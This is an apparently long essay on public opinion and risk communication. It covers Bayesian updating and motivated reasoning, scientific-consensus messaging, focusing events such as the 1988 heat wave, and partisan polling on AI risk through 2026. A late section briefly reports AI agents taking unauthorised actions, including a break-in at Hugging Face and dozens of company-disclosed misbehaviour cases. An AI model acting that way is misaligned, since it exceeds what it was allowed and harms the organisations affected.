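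Suppose both then read a rebuttal from a private institute that only Ben trusts. Ben thinks the institute would publish it 80% of the time if the additive were safe and 20% if it were harmful, so his belief that the additive is harmful falls to about 6%. Anna thinks the institute would publish it either way, so she stays at 50%.

They are now 44 points apart, although neither wanted a particular answer to be right. Two people who shared their opinions of the panel and the institute but had read nothing would both still be at 20%. A survey would find disagreement only between the well-informed pair. Kahan and colleagues found a weaker version of this pattern.

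### Evidence that could separate the two explanations

Suppose Gail also rejects the panel's report, but only because she dislikes its conclusion. She would have praised the same panel for finding the additive safe. An experiment could test for this bias by randomly varying the panel's conclusion and checking whether people think better of the panel when they like what it concluded.

This test isn't enough by itself, because someone who thinks a panel exaggerates dangers has good reason to believe it when it finds none. Researchers also need to ask people beforehand how often the panel would announce a danger if there was one, and how often if there wasn't. They can then calculate how far each person's belief should move. If people's beliefs consistently move less than this after unwelcome news and more after welcome news, motivated reasoning is the likelier cause. The Cultural Cognition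 Project's *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, by Kahan, likewise defines the bias by contrast with a simple Bayesian model. Even so, Ben may distrust the panel because he disliked its earlier findings, in which case motivated reasoning affected his beliefs before the experiment began.

Another approach is to change people's motives without changing the information they receive. In Bolsen, Druckman and Cook's experiment on an energy law, some participants were told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation. They agreed with their party more than participants without this instruction, according to *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026), which reports an attempt to reproduce the results with AI models. So group loyalty can change opinions. But asking people to justify their opinions, which encourages accuracy, made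 no difference compared with giving no instruction. Perhaps people were already trying to be accurate, or the request was too weak to matter.

Researchers can also vary how much people reason. If people reason mainly to defend their group, their judgments should be less partisan when they reason less. In one experiment, people judged arguments about climate change under time pressure or while holding something else in memory. More reasoning made their judgments more consistent with their existing beliefs about the climate, but it did not increase the effect of party once the researchers accounted for those beliefs. This counts against the claim that clever partisans use their reasoning skills to defend their side.

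Outright backfire also seems uncommon. In *Contested science*, 11.9% of participants held a more extreme version of their original view after seeing evidence on climate change. For nanotechnology, the figure was 8.76%.

General distrust of science does not explain the gap either. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* argues that most Americans of every cultural identity think highly of scientists, and that conflict is confined to a few subjects. Drummond and Fischhoff also found that people who trusted science more were more likely to accept its findings, but that trust did not change how strongly politics or education was linked to their views. Distrust of particular experts could still play a part, since a person may trust doctors and chemists but distrust climate scientists.

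The most direct test would be to raise trust in climate scientists among randomly chosen people and see whether the partisan gap in belief narrows. A US study has the right design for this test. Its *Questionnaire* contains 20 messages, including one explaining that insurance companies rely on climate projections and lose money if the projections are wrong. It also records people's party and their belief in human-caused climate change.

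Overall, the experiments favour differences in trust and prior belief as the explanation for how people react to a single text. The evidence for motivated reasoning is strongest when something reminds people of their party. The two explanations lead to partly the same practical advice. A clearer report will not persuade Ben or Gail, but Ben might believe one from authors he trusts, and Kahan and colleagues also recommend using messengers from different cultural groups.

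### Telling people how many experts agree

Many Americans underestimate how much climate scientists agree. In Norman's 2017 figures, 86% of Democrats but only 53% of Republicans said that most scientists believe global warming is occurring. Telling people what share of climate scientists agree seems like a simple remedy.

In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues proposed that learning that scientists agree makes people more likely to believe in climate change and worry about it, which in turn increases their support for action. In an experiment with 1,104 Americans, a message that 97% of climate scientists agree raised estimates of the agreement by about 13 percentage points. A later experiment with 6,301 Americans replicated the pattern, but people's own beliefs changed only slightly.

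The largest international test is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), with 10,527 participants. It measured effects in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect of the 97% message |
|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 |
| Beliefs about climate change | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry | 0.05 (could be chance) |
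| Support for public action | No direct effect |

If half the public accepts a claim and opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.10 standard deviations toward acceptance raises the share who accept it by about 4 percentage points. Democrats and Republicans were 62 points apart in 2026 on whether humans cause global warming. If the message persuaded only Republicans, it would reduce that gap to about 58 points.

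The message did not widen political divisions. It had larger effects on people who leaned right or had little trust in climate scientists, because more of them had underestimated the agreement among scientists. People can accept a count of how many scientists agree without trusting what the scientists say, which may be why people's estimates of the agreement changed so much more than their beliefs about the climate.

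Critics doubt that the later stages work. Kahan (2017), in *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion*, reanalysed the 2015 experiment and found that people who saw the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs or support for action. Kahan also points out that the partisan gap has persisted through two decades of efforts to publicise the consensus. Kerr and Wilson (2018) followed 356 students for five months and found that the students' estimates of scientists' agreement did not predict their later beliefs about climate change. The most impressive result is also partly a measure of memory, because researchers asked people how many scientists agree shortly after telling them that 97% do.

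The 27-country results answer some of this criticism because they show a small effect on belief compared with a control group. But the samples were not representative of each country, and a single test cannot show whether the effect lasts. Other evidence on duration is mixed. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022) interviewed Americans four times for *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage on climate beliefs and attitudes*. News articles about climate science at first made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Republicans, but the effect faded, and reading sceptical opinion pieces could cancel it.

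A Czech experiment had a more lasting result. Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, told people that 90% of doctors trusted the vaccines, although the most common guess had been 50%. They were more likely than a control group to get vaccinated, and the difference was still there after nine months. Vaccination may be a favourable case because people can act on the information once, whereas support for climate policy has to last through years of argument.

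Experts on AI could not send a similar message about its gravest risks. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Publishing that figure would show people that experts are divided, and messages about expert disagreement tended to have negative effects in the experiments that Gustafson and Rice reviewed. A consensus message would suit a better-documented danger, such as the use of AI for scams, but it would not help people judge the risk of extinction.

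## Sudden events compared with gradually accumulating evidence

Scientists warned about global warming throughout the 1980s, but many Americans first heard of the greenhouse effect during the hot, dry summer of 1988. The ozone hole had drawn attention to the atmosphere just as suddenly three years earlier. Political scientists call these focusing events and have studied why a few change laws while people soon forget the rest.

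### What counts as a focusing event

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term in 1984. He thought that officials often ignore statistics about a problem until something gives it "a little push", which could be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience. This covers almost anything that people notice, so the idea was hard to test. In 1997 Thomas Birkland set stricter conditions, which DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, a paper that Birkland co-wrote, set out as follows:

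- the event is sudden and relatively rare;
- it does harm or reveals that harm is possible;
- the harm falls mainly on a particular place or group;
- policymakers and the public learn of it at almost the same time.

Birkland calls these *potential* focusing events because nobody can know beforehand how much attention one will get. The COVID-19 pandemic does not meet the conditions, since it spread over months and across the world, and experts had expected something like it. The boundary isn't sharp, though, because in the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and the Ebola epidemic of 2014, case numbers rose so fast that they alarmed governments much as a sudden disaster would.

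An event can affect attention, belief and policy separately. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings get enormous attention in the United States, but they seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such bitterly disputed issues, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem. Heat waves can change people's answers to pollsters without affecting legislation.

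### How attention rises and fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described the usual course of public attention to a problem in five stages:

1. Experts know about the problem, but the public takes little interest.
2. Something alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People realise what a solution would cost and who would have to pay.
4. Many of them become discouraged or bored.
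5. Another issue takes over, and the old one gets only occasional bursts of interest.

The historian Weart (2018) points out in *The Public and Climate* that editors contribute to the decline because they have limited space and dislike repeating a story without fresh news. Psychologists have also suggested that people have a "finite pool of worry", so when a new threat appears they worry less about an old one.

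Downs thought that a problem in the last stage still gets more attention than it did before its discovery. A simple model shows why this remainder matters. Suppose an event raises the share of people who are very worried, and a fixed fraction of the extra worry survives each month:

*extra worry after n months = initial rise × (fraction surviving each month)ⁿ*

The table uses invented numbers. The event raises worry by 10 points, and 80% of the extra worry remains from one month to the next. The middle column shows the same event if 2 of the 10 points never fade. The last column shows slowly accumulating evidence that adds 0.2 points of worry every month.

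| Months later | Event, all of it fades | Event, 2 points last | Steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| 12 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |

Steady growth overtakes the fading event in the ninth month. If similar events keep happening every *t* months, each adds 10 points to whatever remains from the earlier ones. The extra worry just before each new event then settles at

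*10 × 0.8ᵗ ÷ (1 − 0.8ᵗ)*

| Months between events | Just before the next event | Just after it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.7 | 10.7 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 13.6 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 20.5 |

Yearly disasters have almost no lasting effect on worry. Disasters every three months keep worry at least 10 points above its old level, but only while they continue. A year after the last one, worry is less than 2 points above that level.

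The change is permanent only if part of each rise lasts. If 2 points of each rise last, ten yearly events add 20 points, close to the 24 points from steady growth over the same decade. A pollster who asked once a year could hardly tell the two patterns apart.

### The summer of 1988

Official reports had done little to publicise global warming. In 1983 the Environmental Protection Agency warned that it could be catastrophic, and within days the National Academy of Sciences published a much more reassuring report. The contradiction drew press attention, but coverage was falling again by 1984. In November 1987 the climate scientist James Hansen, director of a NASA institute in New York, told Congress that major greenhouse warming was certain. Newspapers concentrated on a severe winter storm and gave his testimony little space. Hansen told Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that a hearing might work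 better in hot weather, so they scheduled the next one for June.

By then a drought was ruining crops across the country. On the day of the hearing, 23 June, the temperature in Washington reached 98°F (37°C) (Los Angeles Times, *‘Greenhouse Effect’*, 1988). Hansen testified that the Earth was warmer than at any time since measurements began, that the greenhouse effect was very probably the cause, and that it was already making summer heat waves more likely (*Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, 1988). He was 99% confident that the warming trend was real, but said that nobody could blame a specific drought on the greenhouse effect.

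The Associated Press put this caveat in the first sentence of its original story, which it republished for the anniversary (Associated Press, 2018). Some other reporters wrote that Hansen was virtually certain the greenhouse effect had caused the drought. Over the following weeks, the Mississippi fell too low for barges, Yellowstone National Park burned and some shops ran out of air conditioners. Reporters kept asking whether the greenhouse effect was responsible, and Weart thinks the repetition half convinced many people that it was.

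Public attention to climate change rose sharply in the late 1980s. Five leading newspapers each published about two articles a year on global climate change through 1987, and about twenty each in 1988. Members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills. In a November 1989 poll, 79% of respondents had heard of the greenhouse effect, about twice the share in 1986.

Concern seems to have changed less. When pollsters described the problem in 1981, nearly two-thirds of people called it at least somewhat serious. In September 1988, 78% of voters did. The comparison is rough because the questions and samples differed, but it suggests that many people would have been concerned earlier if anyone had brought up the subject.

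The IPCC's first assessment came two years later, so it cannot have caused any of this. Without Hansen and the others who spoke out, however, Americans might have taken the drought for ordinary bad luck. The heat mattered too, since the testimony of November 1987 had drawn little notice without it. Hansen (2021) wrote in *1988*, a draft chapter about that summer, that "Mother Earth was the star." Weart adds that stories about the ozone hole and acid rain had prepared people to believe that pollution could damage the whole atmosphere.

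Coverage declined when the weather returned to normal, and early 1989 was unusually cold. But coverage then fluctuated around a much higher average than in the early 1980s, as Downs would have expected. Environmental groups had made global warming one of their main causes. *Nature*, *Science* and similar magazines had run perhaps one or two significant climate articles a year, and now published one almost every week. These groups and magazines kept supplying reporters with news, which probably explains much of the lasting increase.

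Opponents also became more active. In 1989 oil, car and other companies set up the Global Climate Coalition to fight restrictions on emissions. Before 1988 about three-quarters of climate articles in leading newspapers described the problem and its causes. By the early 1990s more than half discussed remedies or made moral judgments, and journalists relied mainly on people with a political position or an interest group behind them. Democratic and Republican voters were still almost equally worried about climate change in 1989, but the attention had started a public argument about what to do.

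### What weather and disasters do to opinion

Local weather is close to a random experiment, because a town is equally likely to have an unusually hot week whatever its residents think about the climate. In 2012, the political scientists Patrick Egan and Megan Mullin used five national Pew surveys from 2006 to 2008, which asked whether there was "solid evidence" that the Earth was getting warmer. On average, 73% said yes. Egan and Mullin matched each person's postal code to the local weather before the interview.

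PsyPost's *Local weather patterns affect beliefs about global warming* (2012) reports that people were one percentage point more likely to express belief in global warming for every 3°F (1.7°C) by which the past week had been warmer than normal. Cool weather lowered belief to a similar degree. Heat waves, defined as at least seven days in the previous three weeks that were 10°F or more above normal, raised belief by 5.0 to 5.9 percentage points, but the effect had disappeared among people interviewed 12 or more days afterwards. Mullin also called the effects of temperature "fairly short-lived" in an interview, *Why are we more divided than ever on climate change?* (2015).

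Such small, brief effects would add up to little as the climate warms. If the United States became permanently 3°F warmer, belief would rise by one point if people kept comparing each week with the old normal, and not at all if they got used to the new one.

Estimates covering a longer period give slightly more reason to expect lasting change. Bergquist and Warshaw (2019) estimated concern about the climate in each state over many years. National concern peaked in 2000 and 2017, and followed a trend similar to that of temperature. Two peaks could match by coincidence, so the comparison between states is better evidence. In that comparison, concern responded "modestly" to local temperatures. Bergquist and Warshaw expect concern to grow as the climate warms, but think warming alone is unlikely to produce a consensus. The national studies by Brulle and Carmichael reached different conclusions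 about whether extreme weather matters, perhaps because a national average hides most of this local variation.

Wildfires do more damage than warm weeks, and researchers have measured their effect on votes as well as survey answers. *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas* (Hazlett and Mildenberger, 2020) compared Californian neighbourhoods that had fires at different times. Among people living within 5 kilometres of a fire, support for costly climate-related ballot measures rose by 5 to 6 percentage points. The increase occurred in Democratic areas but not in Republican ones, so fires can widen the political divide. The study measured votes by area, so some of the people who changed their vote in Democratic areas may have been Republicans.

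By contrast, personal experience of wildfires may narrow partisan gaps over climate policy, according to a Stanford News report on a survey of 1,042 people by Stanford University's Bill Lane Center. The survey relied on people's memories of fires, and those who already worry about the climate may remember them better. It also covered adaptation, such as protecting homes, which a Republican can support without accepting that humans cause global warming. The voting study is stronger evidence about measures to limit warming.

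Gazmararian and Milner report the most optimistic results in *Experience and self-interest* (2026). They used interviews with the same 9,500 Americans in 2010, 2012 and 2014 to compare how support for climate policy changed among people who had experienced extreme heat or wildfires and among similar people who had not. Heat raised support by 2 percentage points and wildfires by 4, and the increases lasted up to two years. They occurred only in counties where economic models predict serious damage from climate change. Gazmararian and Milner conclude that people respond to a disaster when limiting warming is in their own interest.

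They also analysed surveys of 148,712 people in 137 countries. A typical-sized increase in heat or a similar shock made people 0.54 percentage points more likely to name climate change as a top risk in their daily lives, again only in the most vulnerable places. Worry about unrelated risks did not change, which suggests the shocks did not simply make people more anxious in general.

Two years is much longer than 12 days, but the two studies measured different things. Egan and Mullin measured a factual belief that most people already held, and an ordinary warm spell is easy to forget. Gazmararian and Milner measured support for policies after more serious events. Neither result applies to every disaster. In 2019 Howe and colleagues reviewed 73 studies of experience and climate opinion and often found no effect, according to Gazmararian and Milner's summary. The studies' designs differed so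 much that their results were hard to combine.

The American interviews also ended in 2014, when the parties were less divided over climate change than they are now. Disasters since then have not produced a lasting national rise in belief that global warming is happening. A smaller share of Americans held that belief in April 2026 than in 2021, even though the Los Angeles fires burned thousands of homes in January 2025. Belief might have fallen further without the fires, but any effect they had was too small or too local to reverse the decline.

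### Why an event needs an interpretation

People can agree that something happened and disagree about its cause. *Record breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions* compared temperature records from American counties with survey responses. Each record-hot day in 2022 made people more likely to think that excessive heat was getting worse, and the effect was stronger among Republicans and people who doubted climate change. Sixteen such days were associated with a difference in perception about as large as that between an average Democrat and an average independent. Republicans who noticed the heat could still attribute it to natural cycles.

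The numbers in Hansen's testimony allow a calculation of how much one hot summer should change a person's mind. By Hansen's definition, a third of summers in the years 1950 to 1980 were hot. Hansen's model put the chance of a hot summer in Washington at 40% to 60% by the late 1980s. With the middle value, the likelihood ratio is

*0.50 ÷ 0.33 = 1.5*

Suppose Ines thinks there is a 50% chance that the greenhouse effect is already changing the climate. One hot summer should raise her belief to 60%, and three in a row should raise it to 77% if each counts as separate evidence. A summer that isn't hot is 50% likely if the greenhouse effect is changing the climate and 67% likely if it isn't, so it should lower her belief from 50% to about 43%.

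The slow rise in global temperature was much stronger evidence than the drought, although the drought put global warming on the front pages and most people had never seen the temperature record. Hansen put the probability of that much warming by chance at about 1%. If the greenhouse effect made it 50% likely, the warming was 50 times as likely with the greenhouse effect as by chance, and Ines's belief should rise from 50% to 98%. Some scientists thought Hansen had gone too far, but even if the probability by chance was 10%, her belief should rise to 83%, which is higher than after three hot summers.

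Ines can do this calculation only if someone has worked out how likely a hot summer is with and without the greenhouse effect. A scientific assessment can publish such figures before the event, when nobody knows which party it will embarrass. The assessment also makes it harder for officials to claim after a disaster that nobody could have foreseen it. DeLeo and colleagues note that such claims are influential because they shift blame from people to chance.

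If no interpretation of an event is ready, campaigners and politicians will compete to supply one. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* describes how people who want a new policy use stories to "capture the meaning" of an event. In a 2018 workshop paper, Birkland writes that the idea that events make problems less ambiguous is appealing but needs careful examination. Politicians may also say nothing. In *Let Us Cook*, the political scientist Zeitzoff reports seeing almost no serious discussion of climate policy during a record heat wave just before the Fourth of July.

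The Fukushima accident shows how differently countries can interpret the same event. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Japanese nuclear plant. Germany, which had extended the lives of its reactors only months before, decided to close them all by 2022. Britain reviewed its safety rules and kept planning new reactors. Neither country faces earthquakes or tsunamis on Japan's scale, so physical danger hardly explains the difference. Germany had a strong Green party and a decades-old anti-nuclear movement, whereas Britain's two largest parties both supported nuclear power.

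In spring 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany's reactor safety commission found that German plants were better protected against flooding and power failure than Fukushima had been. The government instead followed a separate ethics commission, which recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. People can learn from a technical assessment what an accident implies about the risk and still disagree about how much risk to accept.

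### When the first event may be irreversible

Relying on events to persuade people is dangerous if one of them could do permanent damage. Suppose that a technology causes occasional accidents, and that each has a 5% chance of being irreversible. A government that acts after the first accident takes a 5% risk. But DeLeo and colleagues cite research that single events tend not to open the way for new policy, and that governments usually respond to accumulated experience. If it takes three accidents, the risk is

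*1 − 0.95³ = 14%*

If attention fades between accidents and it takes ten, the risk is 40%.

One reply is that small accidents usually come before large ones and give people time to learn. This argument is reasonable when a catastrophe requires several safeguards to fail at once, because some will probably fail separately first. It is less reassuring when damage becomes permanent past some threshold, as with the loss of an ice sheet. People can also draw the wrong lesson from small accidents. The AI incidents of 2026, for example, may persuade some people that AI agents are dangerous and others that companies can contain the damage.

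Governments can also act on a forecast, as US agencies did with CFC spray cans before anyone had observed ozone loss. But some forecasts are wrong, and the public then pays for precautions it did not need. Spray cans were an easy case because the substitutes were cheap.

An assessment panel could make small accidents more useful as evidence by stating in advance which events would count as warnings and how much each should raise the estimated risk. Politicians from different parties might accept these criteria more readily before an accident than after one. But if the first accident could be irreversible, a government has to decide based on the forecast alone.

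## Public opinion on AI risk and its partisan divide

In 2021 and 2023, a larger share of Republicans than Democrats told Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By June 2025 the shares were nearly equal, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats (Pew Research Center, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). In most 2026 polls, Democrats are more worried, though large majorities in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control.

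### How the parties changed places

Public opinion on AI is harder to track over time than opinion on climate change. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most surveys give only a snapshot and that comparable data over many years are rare. A few pollsters have asked the same question repeatedly over a shorter period and broken down the answers by party or ideology.

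In Pew's surveys, the share of Republicans who were more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in 2025, while the share among Democrats rose.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares ideological groups instead of parties. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could cause the end of humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

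Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* found that the partisan gap in confidence in AI had reversed. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By the summer of 2026, it was 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans. The share among all adults stayed at about 46%, so the national figure alone doesn't show the shift. The researchers recruited people online by quota instead of drawing a random sample, which makes the levels uncertain, but a swing this large is hard to dismiss.

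The change of US president between the two Rutgers surveys may explain the reversal. In Zaller's data on the budget deficit, the party out of power was more worried. People may similarly trust AI more when their own party is in charge of it. If so, the gap should shrink or reverse under the next Democratic president. Democrats learning more about AI's dangers would not explain why Republicans became more confident.

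In a 2026 survey, Gallup found that Republicans were still the most trusting political group on AI, but their trust had fallen from 41% to 35% in a year, the largest drop of any group.

### What the parties agree and disagree on

In the newest poll with figures for each party, from late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The poll came from AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. The parties agreed much more about what the government should do. Similar shares of each said that keeping AI under human control and protecting workers were extremely or very important. About eight in ten adults overall said this of each goal (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).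 Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with countries such as China, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

The size of the partisan gap also depends on how strong an answer counts as concern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from March, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were "very concerned" about AI, a gap of 21 points. Including those who were "somewhat concerned" raises the figures to 89% and 78% and narrows the gap to 11 points. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a similar gap in strong answers in September, when 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

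The parties have been closer on broader judgments. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 University of Wisconsin–Madison survey on how risky AI would be for society. The parties were less than two points apart, while age groups differed more. Of people aged 18 to 25, 57% chose one of the two highest risk ratings, compared with 44% of people aged 65 and over. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that, early in 2026, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years.

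In two surveys from the summer of 2026, the partisan gap on AI regulation depended heavily on the wording of the question. Rutgers asked whether the government should regulate AI strictly, because of its risks, or minimally, to promote innovation, and 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans chose strict regulation. The Annenberg researchers asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said yes. The Republican figure is almost the same in both surveys, but the Democratic figure is 18 points higher in the second. A likely reason is that the second question asks people to judge a government that Republicans run.

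Democrats and Republicans also differ about working with other countries. Fox News (2026) found in May that six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate its AI rules with other countries, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone.

Two more polls are worth comparing because one came before the president's "hoax" remark of 14 September 2026 and the other came after it. In May, YouGov (2026) asked about the pace of AI development. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of results, reports whether likely voters in mid-September put safety or innovation first.

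| Poll | Dates | Sample | Answer counted | Dem. | Rep. | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eom and colleagues | 7–16 Oct 2025 | 2,519 adults | AI risky for society (top two of five answers) | 49% | 47% | 2 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 Feb–20 Mar 2026 | 1,330 adults | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 77% | 53% | 24 |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 Mar 2026 | 1,397 adults | "Very concerned" about AI | 49% | 28% | 21 |
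| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | Adults | AI development is moving too fast | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 16 Jun–19 Jul 2026 | 1,320 adults | Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Rutgers | 5 Jul–1 Aug 2026 | 5,154 adults | AI needs strict regulation | 62% | 57% | 5 |
| *Trump and AI* | 15–16 Sep 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Safety matters more than innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
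| YouGov | 18–21 Sep 2026 | Adults, including 1,401 registered voters | AI risks are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Labow | 24–28 Sep 2026 | 2,140 adults | AI is developing "too fast" | 76% | 54% | 22 |

It is tempting to read down the last column as a trend, but only the two Annenberg rows repeat exactly the same question with the same method. The wording rules out several comparisons in particular:

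- The gap did not necessarily grow from 2 points in October 2025 to 24 in September 2026. The Wisconsin researchers counted two of five answers about risk to society, while YouGov counted only the strongest answer about how serious the risks were.
- Pew's figures on concern cannot extend Quinnipiac's. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so someone who feels both strongly may answer "equally". Quinnipiac asks about each feeling separately.
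- Quinnipiac also asked whether AI was developing faster than people had expected, and 58% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans said it was. People can be pleasantly surprised by the pace, so this is not the same as thinking it too fast.

Pollsters also define the parties differently. Pew and the Annenberg researchers count independents who lean towards a party as its supporters. Quinnipiac lists independents separately, so the people it counts in each party are more committed, which probably widens the gap between the parties.

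### The president's "hoax" remark

On 14 September 2026 President Donald Trump dismissed the risks of AI as a hoax. He said that he was a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI and that efforts to limit the technology were part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Five days later he blamed Democrats for the campaign against AI and listed it with other "hoaxes", such as his two impeachments. In the same post he promised a new "AI Force" and an official to lead AI policy (Stan, *Trump's AI Force, and the hoax claim that fails*, 2026).

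This was a strong elite cue because the party's leader gave it and told Republicans whom to blame. It cannot have created the party gap, because Democrats were already 21 points more likely than Republicans to be very concerned in March. It is harder to tell whether it widened the gap.

The first poll after the remark began the next day. In *Trump and AI*, 73% of Republicans still put safety first and only 18% put innovation first. Of all the Republicans polled, 77% approved of Trump's presidency, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI. Another 42% were unsure about his handling of AI, although almost none were unsure about his presidency as a whole. Many Republicans apparently had not yet connected AI with their opinion of Trump. The remark had also had only one or two days to reach them.

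The question about pace allows a longer comparison, from May to late September. Over that period, the share who thought AI was developing too fast went from 77% to 76% among Democrats and from 68% to 54% among Republicans. If each poll included about 500 Republicans, chance could explain a difference of up to about 6 points, so the 14-point drop is probably not due to chance alone. But YouGov conducted the first poll and AP-NORC the second. Different pollsters' results on the cause of global warming were even further apart that spring, so a change of pollster could produce a difference this large. It would be a little odd, though, for a change of pollster to affect Republicans so much and Democrats hardly at all.

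Republicans therefore probably became less worried about the pace between May and September, but the polls can't show that the hoax remark was the reason. During those months, leaders of AI companies also called for a slowdown, and Trump opposed it, saying that China would gain an advantage. Either could have changed Republicans' answers before 14 September. To isolate the remark's effect, a pollster would need to have asked the same question just before and just after it and reported the results by party.

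Republican voters also heard other messages from their own side. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) relays a report by the news channel MS NOW in which more than a dozen Republican lawmakers said they took the risks seriously. They are a small share of the roughly 270 Republicans in Congress, and the interviews don't show how many others agree. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes others who dismissed the warnings as an attempt by AI companies to make money, though these sceptics also distrusted the biggest companies. Still, the energy-law experiment by Bolsen and colleagues implies that some dissent within a party can weaken that party's influence, so even a dozen or so dissenters could have a disproportionate effect.

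Neither party has become the accepted authority on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. In an AP-NORC poll that let people say they trusted neither party, 39% did. Only about half of each party's supporters said their own party would do better.

Trump's later statements were softer. Reuters reported in early November that he did not "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". The latest poll in the table ended on 28 September, so the polls cannot show whether the change of tone affected Republicans.

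### The AI agent incidents

In 2026, companies disclosed many cases of AI agents doing things nobody had authorised, including the break-in at Hugging Face. Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. One might expect such events to make people more worried.

The best available before-and-after comparison shows no sign of this. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives. The share expecting more harm was 44% in April 2025, 55% in March 2026 and 53% in September 2026, according to its March release and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. The rise came before most of the incidents, and the later two-point fall is too small to mean anything.

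This question may be a poor way to detect the effect, because an agent that breaks into a company's computers hardly changes most people's daily lives. In the September poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The March release contains no such question, so Quinnipiac's polls don't show whether that concern had grown. When asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans who use AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but it is a single poll with no earlier one for comparison.

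YouGov described concern as rising quickly in September. The hoax remark, the companies' own warnings and news about rogue agents all came close together, so the polls can't separate their effects. YouGov's series on the end of humanity can't either, because its two readings are three years apart.

The clearest change in 2026 was in opinion about data centres, which house the computers that run AI. In the Annenberg surveys, opposition to new ones in people's own area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. Over the same months, the share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, which could be chance. Growing opposition to local data centres therefore does not necessarily mean that people have become more afraid of AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 72% of opponents gave electricity costs as a reason and 64% gave water use. Some may also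 have been thinking of the dangers of AI itself, which were not on the list of reasons they chose from.

### Whether the public has heard of the International AI Safety Report

None of the polls described here reports how many people have heard of the *International AI Safety Report*. The Annenberg and Wisconsin researchers both asked many questions about AI, but none about the Report. There is therefore no direct evidence that the Report has changed the general public's beliefs.

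The number who know of it is probably small. In the summer of 2026, 24% of Americans told the Annenberg researchers that they had heard little or nothing about AI at all. Even the IPCC's release of August 2021, on a much more familiar subject, was something only 13% of American adults had heard a lot about. Suppose that 3% of adults have heard of the AI Report and that it made those people 20 points more likely to be concerned:

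*national change = 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 points*

The Annenberg surveys could not have detected a change of less than about 4 points on most questions, so even the effect of a report that greatly influenced its readers would not show up in the results.

The timing of the polls makes it hard to isolate the second edition's effect on public opinion. Expectations of harm rose by 11 points between the Quinnipiac polls of April 2025 and March 2026, and the second edition came out in February 2026. New AI models, news about jobs and political argument also came between the two polls. The share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points over the same period, from 56% to 70%, which suggests that people were reacting at least partly to things other than the second edition.

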